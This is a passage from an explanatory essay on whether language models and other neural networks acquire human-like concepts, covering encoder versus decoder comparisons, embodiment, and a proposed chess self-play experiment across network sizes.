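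A system's training task also matters. In Shani and colleagues' study, encoders such as BERT, which learn to represent text, generally matched human categories better than decoders, which learn to predict the next word. The difference remained when the researchers compared model families with similar training data. But encoders and decoders also process text differently, so their training tasks may not fully explain the difference.

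Bodies affect concepts through both senses and actions. People make many of the same movements when using different members of a basic-level category such as "chair", and a language model has only descriptions of those movements. Descriptions can still convey a lot. One commenter on Harwood's essay points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned to speak and could use the same abstractions as other people.

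Language models can also learn human concepts from text, as they may have done with colour names, without sharing the human limits that gave rise to those concepts. Agreement between people and language models is therefore weak evidence that the world makes a concept natural. Disagreement is more informative because it occurs even though the models were trained on human text.

Some similarities arise without training on human text. Networks with random connections are already biased toward simple rules, and small networks trained on the same trials as people show similar interference between related tasks. AlphaZero's human-like concepts are another example. Researchers could use chess for a cleaner test of capacity by training networks of several sizes through self-play and checking which human concepts each one learned. The rules, the goal and the form of the input would be the same for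 every network. A human concept that appeared only in the smaller networks would probably result from limited capacity, while one that appeared at every size would more likely come from the game.
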